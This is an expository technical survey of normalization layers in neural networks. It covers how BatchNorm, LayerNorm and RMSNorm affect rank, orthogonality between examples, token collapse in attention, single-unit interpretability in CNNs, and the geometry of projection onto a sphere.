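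BatchNorm's effect on rank depends on the initial weights. Daneshmand and colleagues changed the range of these weights from the usual $-1/\sqrt d$ to $1/\sqrt d$ to a range of 0 to $2/\sqrt d$. The variance is the same, but all the weights are positive, so the units in a layer compute similar sums. The rank fell despite BatchNorm, and two standard image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, could no longer fit CIFAR-10. Conversely, raising $r$ layer by layer before training allowed deep networks without BatchNorm to learn, and the deepest of them learned faster than their BatchNorm counterparts.

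A high initial rank is not necessary for training, although these results suggest it is. In *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) reran the original comparison with the same code, changing only the scale of the initial weights. The networks without BatchNorm still began with a low rank but reached high training accuracy.

The original scale was too small for ReLU networks. Weights drawn uniformly between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$ have variance $1/(3d)$, and ReLU removes about half of the squared length, so without biases each layer reduces the expected squared length to about a sixth. Over 32 layers, this shrinks the typical length by a factor of almost three trillion. Nachum and colleagues used variance $2/d$, which keeps the expected squared length constant. Part of BatchNorm's advantage in the 2020 comparison therefore probably came from controlling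 the scale.

The measured rank also depends on how small a singular value must be before its direction is treated as absent. The software used in the 2020 experiments sets this cutoff at about 0.001% of the largest singular value at width 128. Nachum and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide random ReLU layer gives a batch full rank if no two inputs are collinear, but a table with full rank can still have rows that are almost parallel. The angles between rows show this more directly than rank does.

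### The orthogonality gap

Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, measured how far a batch is from having all its examples at right angles. Their network again alternates linear layers with BatchNorm without centering, and its weights are Gaussian. Let $H_\ell$ be the table after layer $\ell$, with $n$ examples as rows and $d\ge n$ features as columns, scaled so that the squares of all its entries sum to 1. The Gram matrix $G=HH^\top$ contains the inner products between all pairs of examples. The orthogonality gap is

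$$V(H)=\left\|G-\tfrac1n I\right\|_F ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero when the examples have equal lengths and are all perpendicular. Its largest possible value is $\sqrt{1-1/n}$, which it reaches when all the examples lie on one line. For examples of equal length, the gap is $\sqrt{1-1/n}$ times the root mean square of the cosines between different examples.

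BatchNorm reduces the gap by amplifying the features that reflect the smaller differences between examples. Each new feature is a random mixture of the directions in which the batch varies. When the examples in a batch nearly line up, most features contain a large amount of the dominant direction and become long columns, but a few contain little of it and become short ones. BatchNorm gives all the columns the same length, which increases the relative size of the short ones.

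For two examples of equal length with cosine similarity $c$, the eigenvalues of $G$ are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$. In the limit of infinite width, each layer replaces the ratio of the eigenvalues by its square root. A cosine of 0.8 gives a ratio of 9, which falls to 3, 1.73 and 1.32 over three layers, so the cosine falls to 0.5, 0.27 and 0.14. After that it roughly halves in each layer. Without BatchNorm, the cosine would stay at 0.8 in an infinitely wide linear network, but in a network of finite width random deviations would accumulate until the two examples lined up.

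Daneshmand and colleagues proved the following bound for a network of finite width:

$$\mathbb E\,[V(H_{\ell+1})]\le 2\left(1-\tfrac23a\right)^\ell+\frac{3n}{a\sqrt d}.$$

Here $a > 0$ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of $H$ in every layer up to $\ell$. This singular value is zero when the examples are linearly dependent, so the assumption rules out a batch with two copies of the same image. The first term shrinks exponentially with depth, while the second does not depend on depth. The second term reflects random variation between the features, because $G$ is an average over $d$ columns and the error of such an average typically falls like $1/\sqrt d$.

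The measurements agree with the form of the bound. The gap shrank exponentially over roughly the first 20 layers, then fluctuated around a small constant. Averaged over 500 layers, the gap scaled with width $d$ as about $d^{-0.46}$, close to the $1/\sqrt d$ in the bound. With this exponent, quadrupling the width reduces the gap by a factor of about 1.9.

### How wide a network the bound needs

The numerical value of the bound is much less useful than its form. The squares of the $n$ singular values sum to 1, so the smallest one is at most $1/\sqrt n$. Even with this best value of $a$, the second term is $3n^{3/2}/\sqrt d$. The bound says nothing unless this is below $\sqrt{1-1/n}$, the largest gap that any batch can have, which requires

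$$d>\frac{9n^4}{n-1}.$$

For ten examples, the width must exceed 10,000.

The required width may be even larger. The proof in the preprint's appendix uses the square of the smallest singular value where the theorem has $a$. That square is at most $1/n$, which raises the minimum width for ten examples to 100,000. The table gives both versions.

| Batch size $n$ | Largest possible gap | Minimum width if $a\le 1/\sqrt n$ | Minimum width if $a\le 1/n$ |
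|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 144 | 288 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 32 | 0.98 | about 304,000 | about 9.7 million |

Examples become nearly orthogonal even in networks much too narrow for the theorem's bound to be informative. Daneshmand and colleagues passed two highly correlated examples through networks of width 32, and the examples moved closer to perpendicular from layer to layer. At that width the bound is at least 1.5, more than twice the largest possible gap. The theorem describes the gap in extremely wide networks, so the evidence for orthogonalization in networks of ordinary size comes from the measurements.

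The assumption about $a$ is a further limitation because it applies to every layer, not just the input. Daneshmand and colleagues use the 2020 analysis to argue that it holds when the width grows at least as fast as the square of the batch size. Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, describe the assumption as hard to verify and avoid it by using random orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. Their batches have as many examples as features. If the input examples are linearly independent, the representations become exactly orthogonal as the depth goes to infinity, even at a fixed finite width. The guaranteed convergence is slow, however, because the number of layers needed grows at least as fast as the square of the width.

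Separating similar examples can make training harder. In the infinitely wide network with Gaussian weights, two examples with a cosine of 0.9998 are about one degree apart. After three layers their cosine is 0.52 and they are about 59 degrees apart, whereas two exact copies stay identical at any depth. A tiny change in one input can therefore change the output greatly. Meterez and colleagues suggest this sensitivity as a reason why gradients can explode in deep BatchNorm networks. They proved that gradients in their own network stay bounded at any depth if the inputs are linearly independent, but in their experiments gradients exploded when a batch contained repeated images.

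### Recentering, ReLU and the outlier

Standard BatchNorm also subtracts the mean, so the vectors of the $n$ examples sum to zero immediately afterward. If they have equal lengths, the average cosine between different examples must be $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.11 for a batch of ten, so they cannot all be perpendicular. In a linear network without rescaling, only the first subtraction has any effect, because a batch with mean zero keeps mean zero after any matrix multiplication.

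Recentering has an effect in every layer when ReLU follows it. Nachum and colleagues studied random networks with recentering and ReLU but without division by the standard deviation. After enough layers, all but one example in a batch collapsed into a tight cluster, while the remaining example moved far away in a perpendicular direction. This outlier was usually the example whose vector was longest at the start.

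A batch of ten examples illustrates why this configuration persists. Suppose a feature is 0 for the nine clustered examples and 10 for the outlier. The mean is 1, so recentering gives −1 for each clustered example and 9 for the outlier, and ReLU keeps only the 9. If the feature has the opposite sign, recentering gives 1 for each clustered example and −9 for the outlier, and ReLU sets only the outlier's value to zero. No feature is active for both the outlier and the cluster, so the outlier's inner product with each clustered example is zero. Over many random features of both signs, the outlier's vector is about nine times as long as each vector in the cluster.

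Nachum and colleagues proved that a batch of distinct numbers approaches this configuration in a simplified model, where each new feature is a copy of an old feature or its negative. For Gaussian weights, they proved that the cluster contracts further on average once a batch is close to this configuration. They did not prove that an arbitrary batch reaches it with Gaussian weights, although every batch they tried did.

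The cluster comes from BatchNorm's recentering step, and the near-orthogonal batch comes from its rescaling step. The 2021 theorem includes rescaling but no recentering or ReLU. Rescaling amplifies features that respond weakly to the dominant direction, and these features keep the examples apart. Without rescaling, the features that respond strongly to the outlier dominate every inner product, and the differences within the cluster shrink.

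Neither theorem covers BatchNorm with all its usual parts. Nachum and colleagues measured the angles between examples after 30 layers in random ReLU networks. The typical angle was about 75 degrees (cosine 0.26) with full BatchNorm and about 60 degrees (cosine 0.5) without the recentering. Full BatchNorm kept the examples well apart but not perpendicular. Daneshmand and colleagues likewise found that in random ReLU and convolutional networks, the orthogonality gap fell at first and then levelled off with BatchNorm, but grew with depth without it.

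Daneshmand and colleagues also trained ReLU networks of width 800 on CIFAR-10 without BatchNorm. Deeper networks started with larger gaps and had higher losses after 30 passes through the data. In a 20-layer network, the gap shrank during training. When they chose initial weights that made the representations orthogonal, training no longer slowed with depth. In their 2020 experiments, by contrast, training largely preserved the initial differences in rank between 32-layer networks. Training can therefore separate examples that start close together, but in very deep networks it may not progress far enough to do so.

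### LayerNorm needs a nonlinear function

LayerNorm treats each example separately, so it cannot compare the examples in a batch and spread them out. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, showed that it can still help to make them orthogonal when the network contains a nonlinear function. They measure how close a Gram matrix is to a multiple of the identity by its isometry,

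$$\mathcal I(G)=\frac{\det(G)^{1/n}}{\operatorname{tr}(G)/n},$$

where the determinant $\det(G)$ is the squared volume that the vectors span and the trace $\operatorname{tr}(G)$ is the sum of their squared lengths. The isometry is 1 for perpendicular vectors of equal length and 0 for linearly dependent ones. For two vectors of lengths $p$ and $q$ at an angle $\theta$, it is $2pq\sin\theta/(p^2+q^2)$.

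Joudaki and colleagues proved that dividing every vector by its own length never lowers the isometry. The proof holds for any vectors, including those in trained networks. But the division doesn't change any angles, so the whole increase comes from making the lengths equal. For example, two perpendicular vectors of lengths 1 and 3 have an isometry of 0.6, which rises to 1 after the division, while the angle between them stays at 90 degrees. Joudaki and colleagues also found that LayerNorm raised the isometry between tokens in the last six blocks of pretrained GPT-2, but this does not necessarily mean that the tokens moved apart in direction.

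Their second theorem does concern angles. It describes random networks of infinite width in which every layer applies a weight matrix, then a nonlinear function, then LayerNorm. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between two examples before such a layer. The values that a random unit computes for them are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, and the cosine after the layer is

$$\rho'=\frac{c_1^2\rho+c_2^2\rho^2+c_3^2\rho^3+\dots}{c_1^2+c_2^2+c_3^2+\dots}.$$

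The numbers $c_k$ are the coefficients of the activation function when it is expanded in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to normally distributed inputs. The new cosine is a weighted average of $\rho$ and its higher powers. When $|\rho|<1$, the higher powers are closer to zero than $\rho$, so the cosine shrinks in every layer and the Gram matrix approaches the identity. If the activation function is linear, only $c_1$ is nonzero, so $\rho'=\rho$ and LayerNorm doesn't change the angles. BatchNorm reduces the cosine even in a linear network, as the two-example calculation showed.

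The speed of this decay depends on $\beta=2-c_1^2/(c_1^2+c_2^2+\dots)$. Joudaki and colleagues proved that $|\rho|/(1-|\rho|)$ shrinks by at least a factor of $\beta$ in each layer. For ReLU, $\beta$ is about 1.27, and repeatedly applying the formula for $\rho'$ reduces a cosine of 0.8 to 0.75, then 0.68, then 0.62. In random networks with 5,000 units per layer and 100 examples, the observed decay matched the prediction well.

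Subtracting the mean is essential here. The full expansion of ReLU also has a constant term $c_0$, which LayerNorm removes because the mean over a very wide layer equals $c_0$. If the network only divides by the root mean square, as RMSNorm does, the constant term stays in the average with a weight of 0.32. A cosine of 0.8 then rises to 0.83 after one layer and 0.85 after two, and the examples gradually line up. The order of operations matters for the same reason. When LayerNorm comes before ReLU, the constant term reaches the next weight matrix, whose random signs spread it over the features with an average near zero, so the next LayerNorm removes almost none of it. Joudaki and colleagues found in experiments that changing the order can prevent the Gram matrix from approaching the identity.

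The result does not directly apply to language models with RMSNorm, because the theory leaves out residual connections and attention. It also describes networks at initialization, although the isometry changed relatively little during training in Joudaki and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Networks with a larger $\beta$ learned faster when they had about ten layers, but not when they were deeper.

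### Attention pulls tokens together

In a transformer, the rows of the table $X$ are tokens. An attention layer without residual connections computes $AXW_V$, where $A$ is the attention matrix. Each row of $A$ contains nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so $AX$ replaces every token with a weighted average of the tokens it attends to. The value matrix $W_V$ then applies the same linear map to every average.

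Repeated averaging by attention makes tokens more alike. Suppose the first of two tokens attends only to itself, the second attends equally to both, and $W_V$ is the identity. The first token stays fixed and the second moves halfway towards it in every layer, so after ten layers the distance between them is about a thousandth of what it was. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that tokens converge exponentially to a common vector under general conditions. The query, key and value matrices must satisfy certain size limits, and there must be at least one token that every other token attends to, directly or through intermediate tokens. The causal mask of GPT-type models, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, meets the second condition because all tokens can attend to the first. If tokens attend only to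 their neighbors, information needs more layers to spread and the guaranteed convergence is slower.

Wu and colleagues then added LayerNorm after each attention layer, but their version only does the division, so it amounts to RMSNorm. This division often fails to prevent the collapse. If $W_V$ is orthogonal, it rotates or reflects all the tokens together, which preserves the angles between them. Attention then averages the tokens. The average of two vectors points in a direction between them, and rescaling it doesn't change that direction. Wu and colleagues proved that the tokens still converge to a single point on the sphere if their starting vectors are linearly independent and every token can reach every other through attention. With a causal mask, the proof requires every pair of tokens to start with a nonnegative cosine similarity.

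Other value matrices lead to a different outcome. In their two-dimensional counterexample, the attention weights are the same as in the two-token case above, but every layer uses

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&w\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w>1 .$$

Suppose $w=2$ and the first token has settled at (0, 1), which this matrix leaves unchanged. Let the second token be (−0.5, −0.87). Its average with the first token is (−0.25, 0.07), and multiplying by $W_V$ gives (−0.25, −0.43), which points in the same direction as the second token but is half as long. The division restores the length, so the second token stays in place, 150 degrees away from the first. Without the division, the shortened vector would be too short to offset the first token's contribution to the average in the next layer, and the second token would converge to (0, 1).

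Wu and colleagues generalized this construction to any number of tokens and dimensions. With suitable weights and a causal mask, attention with LayerNorm has stationary configurations of every possible rank, and for a set of starting points with positive volume, the tokens do not collapse to rank one. This contradicts an earlier hypothesis that LayerNorm does not affect rank collapse in attention. However, they proved this only for weights chosen for the purpose, and in their simulations only a relatively small range of starting points led to the higher-rank configurations.

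They also tested variants of BERT, an early transformer language model, on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. With attention alone, the spread of the tokens around their mean fell exponentially with depth for every mask. In models with random weights, adding LayerNorm was enough to keep the spread well above zero. In pretrained models, LayerNorm, residual connections and the other components together stabilized it. This spread does not measure rank, since two opposite vectors have a large spread but lie on one line.

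Wu and colleagues measured the rank of the token vectors and the cosines between them in four complete pretrained models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT). The token vectors kept full rank through all the layers, and their smallest singular value stayed well above zero, so the models avoided rank collapse. But the average absolute cosine between tokens rose with depth, and the tokens still concentrated in a narrow range of directions, a pattern known as anisotropy.

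## What BatchNorm does to single units in trained CNNs

Researchers often study how a CNN recognizes images by inspecting its channels, also called units, one at a time. They may find one that responds to beds and another that responds to wheels. This approach depends on single channels corresponding to things a person can name. BatchNorm standardizes each channel separately, so it could affect that correspondence, and several groups have compared networks trained with and without it.

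### Sparsity and clusters

Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained a CNN with four convolutional layers on MNIST and VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network with and without BatchNorm, from four random initializations. All the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly. On test images, VGG-16 reached 86.0% accuracy with BatchNorm and 79.4% without it. The MNIST networks reached 99.20% and 99.15%, a difference smaller than the variation between initializations.

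Potgieter and colleagues measured sparsity, the fraction of activations that are exactly zero after the ReLU. On MNIST, BatchNorm reduced sparsity in every layer except the last. In VGG-16, it increased sparsity, most of all in the final layers, where sparsity fell in the networks without BatchNorm. They conclude that sparsity does not explain why BatchNorm networks generalize better, since these networks generalized better in both cases. But the MNIST accuracies with and without BatchNorm are too close to show better generalization. That leaves only the VGG-16 result, where BatchNorm increased both sparsity and accuracy.

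The formula for BatchNorm gives no reason to expect a consistent effect on sparsity, because training sets the ratio of shift to gain separately for each channel, and that ratio determines how often a unit is on.

The second measurement concerned how tightly images of the same class cluster. Potgieter and colleagues averaged each channel over all image positions, scaled the resulting vector for each image to length 1, and computed the Davies–Bouldin index of the $k$ classes:

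$$\mathrm{DBI}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\max_{j\ne i}\frac{s_i+s_j}{m_{ij}} .$$

Here $s_i$ measures the spread of class $i$ and $m_{ij}$ is the distance between the centers of classes $i$ and $j$. Two classes with spread 1 whose centers are 4 apart have an index of 0.5, and lower values mean tighter, better separated classes. BatchNorm lowered the index in most layers of both architectures, though not in layers 11 and 12 of VGG-16. When an algorithm grouped the images without their labels, BatchNorm again gave tighter clusters in most layers of VGG-16. On MNIST, it gave slightly looser clusters in every layer except the last.

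These measurements used only training images, which the networks had already memorized. The VGG-16 networks with BatchNorm also trained at ten times the learning rate of those without it, which could account for part of the difference. More fundamentally, the clustering index cannot detect changes in single channels. Rotating all the vectors together would mix the channels but leave the distances, and therefore the index, unchanged. For evidence on single units, we have to rely on three studies from 2017 and 2018.

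### Fewer concept detectors in an AlexNet

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to count the units that match human concepts. They used images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, including colors, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions and marked the regions above that level. They then divided the area these regions share with a concept's labelled regions by the total area the two cover together. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04.

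This threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 100 pixels and a concept covers 200, an overlap of 12 pixels is enough, since 12/288 is about 0.042. Still, among units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

Bau and colleagues added BatchNorm to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early CNN, and trained it to classify scenes. Its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% for the original network, but it had markedly fewer concept detectors. Three more copies of the original with different initial weights had similar numbers of detectors to one another, so initialization probably doesn't explain the drop. However, the comparison includes only one network with BatchNorm.

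Bau and colleagues' suggested explanation is that BatchNorm lets a network rotate the axes of its representations more easily during training. A concept that would otherwise have its own channel might then lie along a direction that mixes several channels. They had already found that randomly rotating the 256 channels of the original AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%.

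The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can reverse it. In an extended version of the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network can also learn from rotated channels. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the layers above. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotated channels and 51.9% with the original ones.

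Concept detectors can still form in networks with BatchNorm. In the same extended study, ResNet-152, whose standard design includes BatchNorm, had detectors for more concepts than AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 or DenseNet-161. VGG-16, whose original design predates BatchNorm, ranked first relative to the number of units in the layer. These architectures also differ in depth and width, so the ranking cannot isolate BatchNorm's effect.

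### Lower class selectivity, more information

A unit can also be selective for one of the classes that the network learns to distinguish. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured this with the index

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit with the same average response to every class.

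Morcos and colleagues trained 11-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10, four with BatchNorm and four without. Channels were substantially less selective in the networks with BatchNorm. The networks without it also contained dead channels, which never respond and have a selectivity index of 0, so excluding them would presumably widen the gap.

They also measured mutual information, which is how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and found that BatchNorm increased it. The two results are compatible. Suppose a unit responds to ten equally common classes with activations of exactly 1, 2, 3, ..., 10, one for each class. Its selectivity is only (10 − 5)/(10 + 5), or 0.33, but its activation identifies the class completely, so it provides 3.32 bits of information. A unit that responds to one class and is silent for the other nine has a selectivity of 1 but provides only 0.47 bits.

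The selectivity index is also sensitive to BatchNorm's learned shift. Suppose that, before BatchNorm adds the shift, a unit's values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for one class and 0 for all others. With a gain of 1, the index after the ReLU is as follows.

| Shift | Share of images from other classes that activate the unit | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 0.86 |
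| 0 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.47 |

The distance between the classes before the ReLU is the same in all three rows. Part of the drop in selectivity could therefore come from units being active more often. The sparsity results do not settle this, because BatchNorm made units active less often in Potgieter and colleagues' VGG-16 networks, which were also trained on CIFAR-10.

Morcos and colleagues tested how much the networks rely on single units by setting more and more channels to zero, in random order. Accuracy fell more slowly in the networks with BatchNorm. A channel's selectivity poorly predicted its importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing a highly selective channel tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one (a rank correlation of −0.43), mainly because of the early layers.

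### Which classes suffer when a unit is removed

Removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in the worst-affected class.

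Zhou and colleagues then added BatchNorm to all five convolutional layers. Overall accuracy was similar, but throughout the network, removing a unit reduced accuracy less for the class it affected most. They interpret this to mean that each unit carries less class information, which seems to contradict the higher mutual information that Morcos and colleagues found.

However, removing a unit measures how much the rest of the network depends on it, not how much information it contains. If three units all respond to beds, removing one may do little harm even though each is informative. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raise this redundancy as a general problem with removing single units. BatchNorm networks might therefore have more informative units and still depend less on any one of them. The datasets and architectures also differed, so we cannot tell whether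 both effects would occur in the same network.

### Selective, interpretable and readable

The selectivity and dissection results concern different properties. A wheel detector is easy to interpret but may respond to cars, buses and bicycles, which gives it low class selectivity. Lower selectivity therefore doesn't imply that units are harder to interpret, and Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity only for classes. The evidence that units are less interpretable with BatchNorm comes from a single AlexNet in *Network Dissection*. Zhou and colleagues' 2018 study counted concept detectors for dropout but not for BatchNorm.

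High scores on either measure can also exaggerate how well a unit recognizes objects. A unit that responds only to pictures of lamps has a selectivity of 1, even if it misses 90% of them. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested units in AlexNet on more than 700,000 correctly classified images. The most selective units missed many images of their preferred class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. They found the same problems in units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that *Network Dissection* had labelled object detectors.

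Neither property determines how much information a whole layer makes available. A class is linearly readable if some weighted sum of a layer's channels separates it from the other classes. Rotating the channels does not change this, because rotating the weights the same way gives the same sum. A CNN's final layer computes such sums, so test accuracy indicates how readable the classes are in the last hidden layer. Accuracy with BatchNorm was slightly higher in AlexNet and much higher in VGG-16, so by this measure BatchNorm did not make the classes less readable. Test accuracy is less informative about earlier layers, or about concepts such as beds and wheels that are not among the classes.

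### Testing the rotation explanation

BatchNorm leaves correlations between units in place, so it doesn't whiten the activations, although Bau and colleagues based their explanation on the idea that it does. The difference matters when activations are rotated. Whitened activations keep variance 1 in every direction under any rotation, so whitening favors no particular set of axes.

BatchNorm's output depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two uncorrelated channels have variances of 9 and 1. BatchNorm turns their elongated cloud into a round one. If we first rotate the channels by 45 degrees, both have variance 5 and their correlation is 0.8, so the cloud is still three times as long as it is wide after BatchNorm. The ReLU also depends on the axes. It changes (1, −1) to (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged,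 so the output has length 1.41 instead.

A network therefore cannot freely rotate its channels before BatchNorm and the ReLU and have the next layer reverse the effect. The random rotation in *Network Dissection* was harmless because the inverse rotation could follow immediately. This means BatchNorm does not make every rotation of a layer's axes equivalent, but a weaker explanation is still possible, that BatchNorm might change training so that concepts more often end up spread over several channels.

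Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units from ResNet18, another design that normally includes BatchNorm, had effects more concentrated on particular classes than removing random directions did. They found the same in AlexNet. This is some evidence that BatchNorm does not erase the special role of single units, though BatchNorm could still weaken that role.

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaced BatchNorm with a layer that, unlike BatchNorm, removes correlations and aligns its axes with chosen concepts, with no reported loss of accuracy. A network can therefore have both normalized activations and interpretable axes, at least when training explicitly encourages it.

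A direct test would look for the missing concepts along other directions in a BatchNorm network. Leavitt and Morcos ran a similar test on networks trained with a penalty on class selectivity. In a ResNet18, the penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. To check whether the selectivity had only moved to other directions, they searched for the weighted sums of channels with the highest selectivity. Stronger penalties lowered this maximum in all but the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. They also compared the networks using a similarity measure that ignores rotations, and found that the penalty had done more than rotate the activations.

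None of the four comparisons of networks with and without BatchNorm includes this test. Finding a rotation that restores the missing detectors in an AlexNet with BatchNorm would support Bau and colleagues' explanation. If no rotation restores them, BatchNorm more likely changed which features the network learns.

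## LayerNorm and RMSNorm as projection onto a sphere

LayerNorm and RMSNorm place each example's vector on a sphere during both training and inference, so the next layer receives a direction but not the original length. BatchNorm instead places each feature's column of values across the batch on a sphere, so individual examples can still have different lengths.

### The two maps in vector form

With $\varepsilon$ neglected and every gain equal to 1, RMSNorm divides a vector $x$ by its root mean square, $\|x\|/\sqrt d$:

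$$R(x)=\frac{x}{\|x\|/\sqrt d}=\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

The output has the direction of $x$ and length $\sqrt d$. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* points out that it is also the point nearest to $x$ on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, which is why the word "projection" fits. Fixing the length leaves $d-1$ numbers free, so the sphere's surface has $d-1$ dimensions.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. Let $\mathbf 1$ be the uniform vector, whose length is $\sqrt d$, and let $\hat{\mathbf 1}=\mathbf 1/\sqrt d$ be the unit vector in the same direction. The mean of the coordinates is $\mu=(\mathbf 1\cdot x)/d$, so

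$$\mu\mathbf 1=\frac{\mathbf 1\cdot x}{d}\,\mathbf 1=(x\cdot\hat{\mathbf 1})\,\hat{\mathbf 1}.$$

The right-hand side is the component of $x$ along the uniform vector. Subtracting the mean from every coordinate removes exactly this component and leaves $Px$, where $P=I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$. The coordinates of $Px$ sum to zero, and its length is $\sqrt d$ times the standard deviation $\sigma$ of $x$. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore gives

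$$L(x)=\sqrt d\,\frac{Px}{\|Px\|}=R(Px).$$

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits LayerNorm into these two steps, a projection and a rescaling. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) gives the last form, LayerNorm as RMSNorm of the centered vector.

The vectors perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$ form a space of $d-1$ dimensions, and the surface of a sphere in that space has $d-2$. Papers differ on which number they report. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives $d-2$. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, refers to a $(d-1)$-dimensional hypersphere, using the dimension of the space containing the sphere. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, also gives $d-1$, because he includes the sphere's interior.

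RMSNorm maps every positive multiple of $x$ to the same output. These multiples form a ray, which has one dimension, so the outputs form a surface with $d-1$ dimensions. LayerNorm maps every vector $\alpha x+\beta\mathbf 1$ with $\alpha>0$ to the same output. These vectors form a half-plane, which has two dimensions, so the outputs form a surface with $d-2$ dimensions.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ only slightly in a wide model. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) proves that dividing a vector of $d-1$ coordinates by its length is equivalent to LayerNorm on $d$ coordinates with a linear map before and after it. The first map rotates the smaller space into the hyperplane perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$, where every vector already has zero mean, and the second rotates it back and corrects the scale. Apart from such linear maps, LayerNorm at width 4,096 is equivalent to RMSNorm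 at width 4,095.

### LayerNorm's circle in three dimensions

For $d=3$, the vectors whose coordinates sum to zero form a plane through the origin. This plane cuts the sphere of radius $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ in a circle, so every LayerNorm output has the form

$$L(x)=\sqrt3\,(\cos\theta\,e_1+\sin\theta\,e_2),\qquad e_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1,0),\quad e_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(1,1,-2).$$

LayerNorm reduces the three input numbers to the single angle $\theta$. For (1, 2, 3), the deviations from the mean are (−1, 0, 1). Their inner products with $e_1$ and $e_2$ are −0.71 and −1.22, which gives $\theta=240°$ and the output (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The vectors (10, 20, 30) and (6, 7, 8) have the same angle. The vector (3, 2, 1) has $\theta=60°$, on the opposite side of the circle. RMSNorm's outputs can lie anywhere on the sphere.

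All inputs with the same $\theta$ form a half-plane, and these half-planes meet along the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1), like the pages of a book at its spine. On this line all three coordinates are equal, so $\sigma=0$ and the formula without $\varepsilon$ is undefined. Near the line, a tiny change in the input can flip the sign of the output. For example, (5, 5, 5.01) gives (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), while (5, 5, 4.99) gives (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). RMSNorm is this sensitive only near the zero vector.

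### What gain, shift and epsilon do to the sphere

The gain multiplies coordinate $j$ by $\gamma_j$, which stretches RMSNorm's sphere into an ellipsoid with semi-axes of length $\sqrt d\,|\gamma_j|$ along the coordinate axes. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* proves that, for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm with $d\ge3$ and no zero gains, the result is a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value. A gain of zero flattens the ellipsoid completely along that coordinate.

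LayerNorm's outputs also move to a tilted hyperplane. Before the gain, the coordinates $\hat y_j$ of an output sum to zero. After it, the coordinates are $\gamma_j\hat y_j$, and

$$\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{1}{\gamma_j}\,(\gamma_j\hat y_j)=\sum_{j=1}^d\hat y_j=0,$$

so every output is perpendicular to the vector with entries $1/\gamma_j$. Riechers derives this direction and also the axes of the resulting ellipsoid, whose semi-axes have length $\sqrt{d\zeta}$ for each nonzero eigenvalue $\zeta$ of $PG^2P$, where $G$ is the diagonal matrix of gains.

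With gains (1, 1, 2), for example, RMSNorm's sphere becomes an ellipsoid with semi-axes 1.73, 1.73 and 3.46. LayerNorm's circle becomes an ellipse with semi-axes 1.73 and 3, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $PG^2P$ are 1 and 3. The ellipse lies in the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, ½). The gains move the output (−1.22, 0, 1.22) to (−1.22, 0, 2.45).

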